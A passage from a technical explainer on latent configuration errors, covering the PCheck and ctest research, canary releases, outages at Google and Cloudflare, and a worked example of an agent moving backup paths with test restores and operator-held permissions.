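Each report also covers only one run. An approved script's effects may depend on the date, on chance or on a file that changes later, so the script needs to be checked again the next time it runs. Some commands do no harm when they run but set up something that will act later. Wu and colleagues instruct the approver to look for such commands, but when a command installs a Git hook, the report can show only that there is a new file.

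## Checking for effects that appear later

A Git hook does nothing until the next commit, and many settings have no effect until a program uses them. A wrong value in such a setting, called a latent configuration error, can get through a review, a restart and a day of normal traffic because no code has used it yet. It may first cause a problem when a server fails and another has to take over (a failover), when a nightly job runs, or when traffic peaks.

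*Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) measures how common it is for configuration errors to cause failures only later, and describes a case involving the web proxy Squid. One user had set Squid's helper program to a file that didn't exist. Squid needed the helper only when it rotated its logs (closed the old log file and started a new one), so it ran normally for days before hanging for more than seven hours. Finding the cause took 48 hours and two incorrect patches.

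### How common and how severe latent errors are

The researchers first looked at configuration problems that customers had reported to a large US storage company. Latent errors made up 47.6% of all the problems but 75.0% of the most severe ones. By these figures, a latent error was about 3.3 times as likely to be severe as one that appeared at startup. Latent errors also took 31% longer to diagnose on average. They probably make up a smaller share of all mistakes, reported or not, because when a program won't start, people can often fix it without reporting the problem.

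Xu and colleagues then read the code for 182 settings that control failure handling, backup, recovery and logging in six open-source systems. They looked for bad values that could get past startup and cause a failure later. To confirm each one, they entered the bad value, started the system and then made it use that value. For HDFS, the file system mentioned earlier, they killed the active main server to see whether the standby would take over.

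| System | Settings studied | No check at startup | Not used at startup | Open to latent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 44 | 41 | 17 | 17 |
| YARN | 35 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| HBase | 25 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Apache | 14 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Squid | 21 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| MySQL | 43 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 182 | 107 | 43 | 37 |

Most of the 107 unchecked settings could not cause latent errors, because the program used them during startup and a bad value would have failed immediately. A clean restart is therefore fairly good evidence that the settings used at startup are valid, but it is no evidence about settings used only later.

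Settings for handling faults are the most prone to delayed effects because a program needs them only after something else has gone wrong. A mistake in one can turn a failure the system should have survived into an outage. In HDFS, a mistyped timeout or a missing key file stops the standby server from taking over, and the whole file system becomes unavailable. These settings are also hard to test because someone has to cause a failure first. The researchers chose to study these settings for this reason, so the overall rate of 20% (37 of 182) doesn't apply to settings in general.

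### How PCheck runs the later code early

A program already contains the code that will eventually use a setting. Xu and colleagues built PCheck to run a harmless version of that code at startup. One of their examples is MySQL's `log_error` setting, which specifies the file where error messages are written.

Like SPEX, PCheck first follows the setting's value through the program to the instructions that use it. The value of `log_error` passes through four functions to `freopen`, which closes the current log and opens the named file.

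PCheck then copies these instructions into a small function called a checker. The `freopen` call also requires a setting for how to open the file, so PCheck searches backwards through the code and finds that MySQL opens it to add text at the end. If a value depends on something that can't be determined in advance, such as a user's request, PCheck leaves out the instruction that uses the value and those that follow. It also leaves out the conditions under which the program would normally reach this code, so it can check a failover setting without causing a failure.

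Running the copied instructions unchanged could do damage, in this case by closing the live log. PCheck therefore gives each checker its own copies of shared variables and replaces risky calls with harmless ones. Here, it replaces reopening the log with a test of whether MySQL would be allowed to write to the file.

The checkers run at the end of startup, before the program accepts any work. PCheck reports a misconfiguration if the copied code causes an error or reaches a point where the program would have stopped or logged an error. The checkers can also run periodically to catch later problems, such as a deleted file.

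PCheck caught 44 of 58 real latent errors (76%). It caught 29 of the 37 that the researchers had discovered themselves and 15 of the 21 that had caused past failures (71%). The 71% rate is the fairer estimate because the 37 new errors had inspired PCheck's design. PCheck caught all 20 errors in a value's type, format or permitted range, but only 14 of 19 wrong file paths and 10 of the other 19 errors.

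The researchers also ran the checkers on 830 configuration files that users had posted online. The checkers found 282 errors, with three false alarms. Two thirds of these errors depended on the machine running the check, for example because a path didn't exist on it, and many of the values were probably correct on the machine they came from. An agent should therefore run such checks on the machine where the setting will take effect. Running all the checkers took less than a second.

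PCheck can't detect when a legal value is wrong, such as a timeout that is too short. It doesn't examine the contents of files, so it would accept a corrupted file with the right name. It also can't trace a setting into a shell command.

### Ctests

Software tests can catch some of these errors because they check what the program does. Mature projects have thousands of tests, but the tests usually run with default or invented settings. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces ctests, ordinary software tests that run with the settings an operator is about to deploy.

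To create ctests, developers first modify the function that reads settings so that it supplies the production values, and then log which settings each test uses. Some tests work only with a particular value. If a test sets a value itself, or fails when the tool tries other valid values, the tool removes that setting from the test's list. If P_t is the list that remains for test t, and D is the set of settings in a proposed change, then the tests to run are those for which

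P_t ∩ D ≠ ∅

A test runs if it covers at least one changed setting. The researchers made 7,974 ctests from the existing tests of five systems.

One failure in Hadoop shows why checking values isn't enough. An operator changed `hadoop.security.authorization` from `false` to `true`, which is also a legal value and the more secure one. The change activated code with an undiscovered bug that made Hadoop reject an administrative command for refreshing the queue of waiting requests. The failure appeared only when someone used that command. PCheck would have accepted the new value, but a ctest made from an existing test of the command failed immediately. In a more recent case, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), Google traced a two-hour rise in errors in its Gemini service to a configuration change that enabled a faulty code path.

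Sun and colleagues reproduced 64 real failures and created ctests from the software version in which each one occurred. The figures for PCheck are upper limits, calculated on the assumption that its analysis makes no mistakes.

| Cause | Failures | Caught by PCheck | Caught by automatic ctests | Caught after editing some tests by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | 51 | 41 | 41 | 51 |
| Bug exposed by a valid setting | 13 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
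| Total | 64 | 41 | 51 | 62 |

The researchers edited 11 tests by hand after they knew which failures to look for. An operator can't know this in advance, so 51 of 64 (80%) is a more realistic detection rate than 62 of 64 (97%).

Ctests also missed 28% of 1,055 errors that the researchers introduced deliberately. In about three quarters of these misses, no test triggered the effect or checked for it. In the rest, the software corrected or hid the error.

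The study reports no false alarms on 92 configuration files from public images, but 76 of the 85 values its tests rejected were correct in their original environment. Those 76 failed because the researchers used a different machine and newer versions of the software. The study doesn't count these as false alarms, but an operator whose test machine differs from production would probably count many such results.

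Running all the relevant ctests for one file took from under two minutes on average for Alluxio, a data storage system, to about two hours for HDFS. An agent could run them before a deployment, but not after every edit.

### Gradual release

Tests can't reproduce production exactly, so operators often first release a change to a small share of machines, called the canary. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives but gets only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Google recommends watching a few signals that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses, and comparing the canary with machines that still run the old version. A canary released at a quiet hour may not reveal faults that appear only under heavy load. Much of this work can be automated. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018)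 describes a system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day at Google, including configuration changes.

A canary reveals a latent error only if something uses the setting during the trial. Before its outage in June 2025, Google had released new code region by region without trouble because nothing triggered the faulty part, according to its incident report, quoted by Willison (2025). Then someone added a policy with blank fields, which spread around the world within seconds and made the program crash in every region. Google said a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault before production, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

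A rough calculation shows how easily a canary can miss a rare event. If m machines each use a setting r times a day on average, at random times, the chance of at least one use in t days is

1 − e^(−mrt)

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, each of which fails over about once a year. A canary of 50 machines has only a 13% chance of at least one failover in a day, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 22 days. Triggering a failover in a test is much faster.

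Scheduled tasks need the same treatment. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new task that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare's network. Its request for the list of blocks to remove left out a value, so the server returned every customer's blocks. Engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take, but not the task running on its own. The task started ten minutes after the release and withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. A trial run on a copy with several blocks, only one marked for removal, would probably have exposed the mistake.

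Stopping the task didn't restore the service. Some customers could reactivate their addresses themselves, but about 300 blocks had also lost related settings, and engineers needed more than four hours to restore them all. Cloudflare plans to add a safeguard that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly.

### Delayed damage from agents' changes

There seems to be little research on how often coding agents introduce latent configuration errors. The closest measurement concerns code rather than configuration. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 sequences of three tasks from real Python projects. The agents did the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own.

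Agents' success rate on these later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass. But agents had solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so many of the failing tests were for work they had never finished. Starting from their own changes was no clear disadvantage when those changes had passed all the tests. The study therefore shows that agents' mistakes persist, but not how much hidden damage agents leave.

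Some faults in agents' work appear only in production. *AgentX* (2026), a report on agents that improve a commercial recommendation system, describes code that looked correct but silently did nothing because an agent never connected it to the live service.

Agents also can't be relied on to repair delayed damage in time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of online services while about 60 faults appeared over an hour. Some faults came from code changes that had passed the usual tests. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often identified the cause of a fault but almost never fixed the fault within the four to twelve minutes it lasted. The test was unusually hard, with about six faults active at a time, but it suggests that reversing a bad change should be automatic.

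Agents also rely on old evidence. In one group of tasks in *SWE-Shift* (2026), the available evidence described an outdated state of the workspace, and the agent had to check the current state before editing or accepting the work as complete. All 17 systems tested scored zero on this group. A harness should therefore repeat important checks just before a release, even if the agent ran them earlier in the session.

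Agents could also write the missing tests themselves. *FlyCatcher* (2026) comes close by using a neural model to turn existing tests into checks for a running program. Whether agents can write useful ctests for their own configuration changes still seems open.

### A procedure for changing a setting

An agent can start by searching for everything that uses the setting and noting what would cause each use. It can then cause that event in a test:

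| First use | Example | How to trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Failover | Key file that HDFS's standby server needs | Stop the active server in a test cluster |
| Crash | Folder where Apache saves crash records | Crash a test process |
| Maintenance | Helper program for Squid's log rotation | Run `squid -k rotate` on a test server |
| Scheduled task | Cloudflare's removal of addresses | Run the task once on copied data |
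| Peak load | Limit on simultaneous requests | Replay an hour of busy traffic |

If the test passes, the change can go to a small share of machines. For software releases, Cloudflare requires every team to define in advance the signals of success and failure, the release plan, and the steps to take if the release fails. An agent can include the same information with its proposed change, so a reviewer can see what is missing.

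Someone also needs to test the recovery method before it is needed. Cloudflare's engineers normally reach their systems through the company's own products, which may not work during an outage. Cloudflare reported that it therefore built emergency access to 18 key services, and that more than 200 employees practiced using it in April 2026.

### A backup path that nothing reads until a restore

Suppose the disk that holds the online shop's backups is nearly full, and a user asks the agent to move them to a new disk. A nightly job writes the backups, and a separate program restores them. The agent edits both settings:

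```
backup.write_path:  /old/shop -> /archive/shop
restore.read_path:  /old/shop -> /archive/shop
```

The nightly job will use the first setting within a day, but nothing will read the second until someone has to restore the database, perhaps a year later.

A check like PCheck's could catch a mistyped path or a missing permission. It would not detect an incomplete backup, a decryption key that exists only on the old disk, or a new disk that is connected to the current server but not to the one that would replace it after a failure. Finding these problems requires restoring the backup on the replacement server, with the account that a real recovery would use.

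The restore should go into an empty database, never over the live one. The test database also needs to be cut off from the network, because a restored shop might resend old emails or retry old payments. The agent shouldn't have access to the backups, so a separate job can run the test with its own credential. That job would report only whether the restore worked, how long it took, the number of orders in the database and when the latest one arrived. The agent can compare these with figures recorded when the backup was made, without sending customers' data to the model's provider.

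If the company runs several shops, it can move one shop's backups first. If it has only one, the nightly job can write to both disks for a month. During that time, the operator should watch the age and size of the newest backup, the free space on the new disk and the result of a weekly test restore. A missing report should also raise an alarm, because a job that never starts produces no error message.

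The operator should keep the old disk and deny the agent permission to erase it until a scheduled restore from the new disk has succeeded. Once the nightly job stops writing to the old disk, changing `restore.read_path` back no longer safely undoes the move. The restore would appear to work, but every order placed since the last backup on that disk would be missing.
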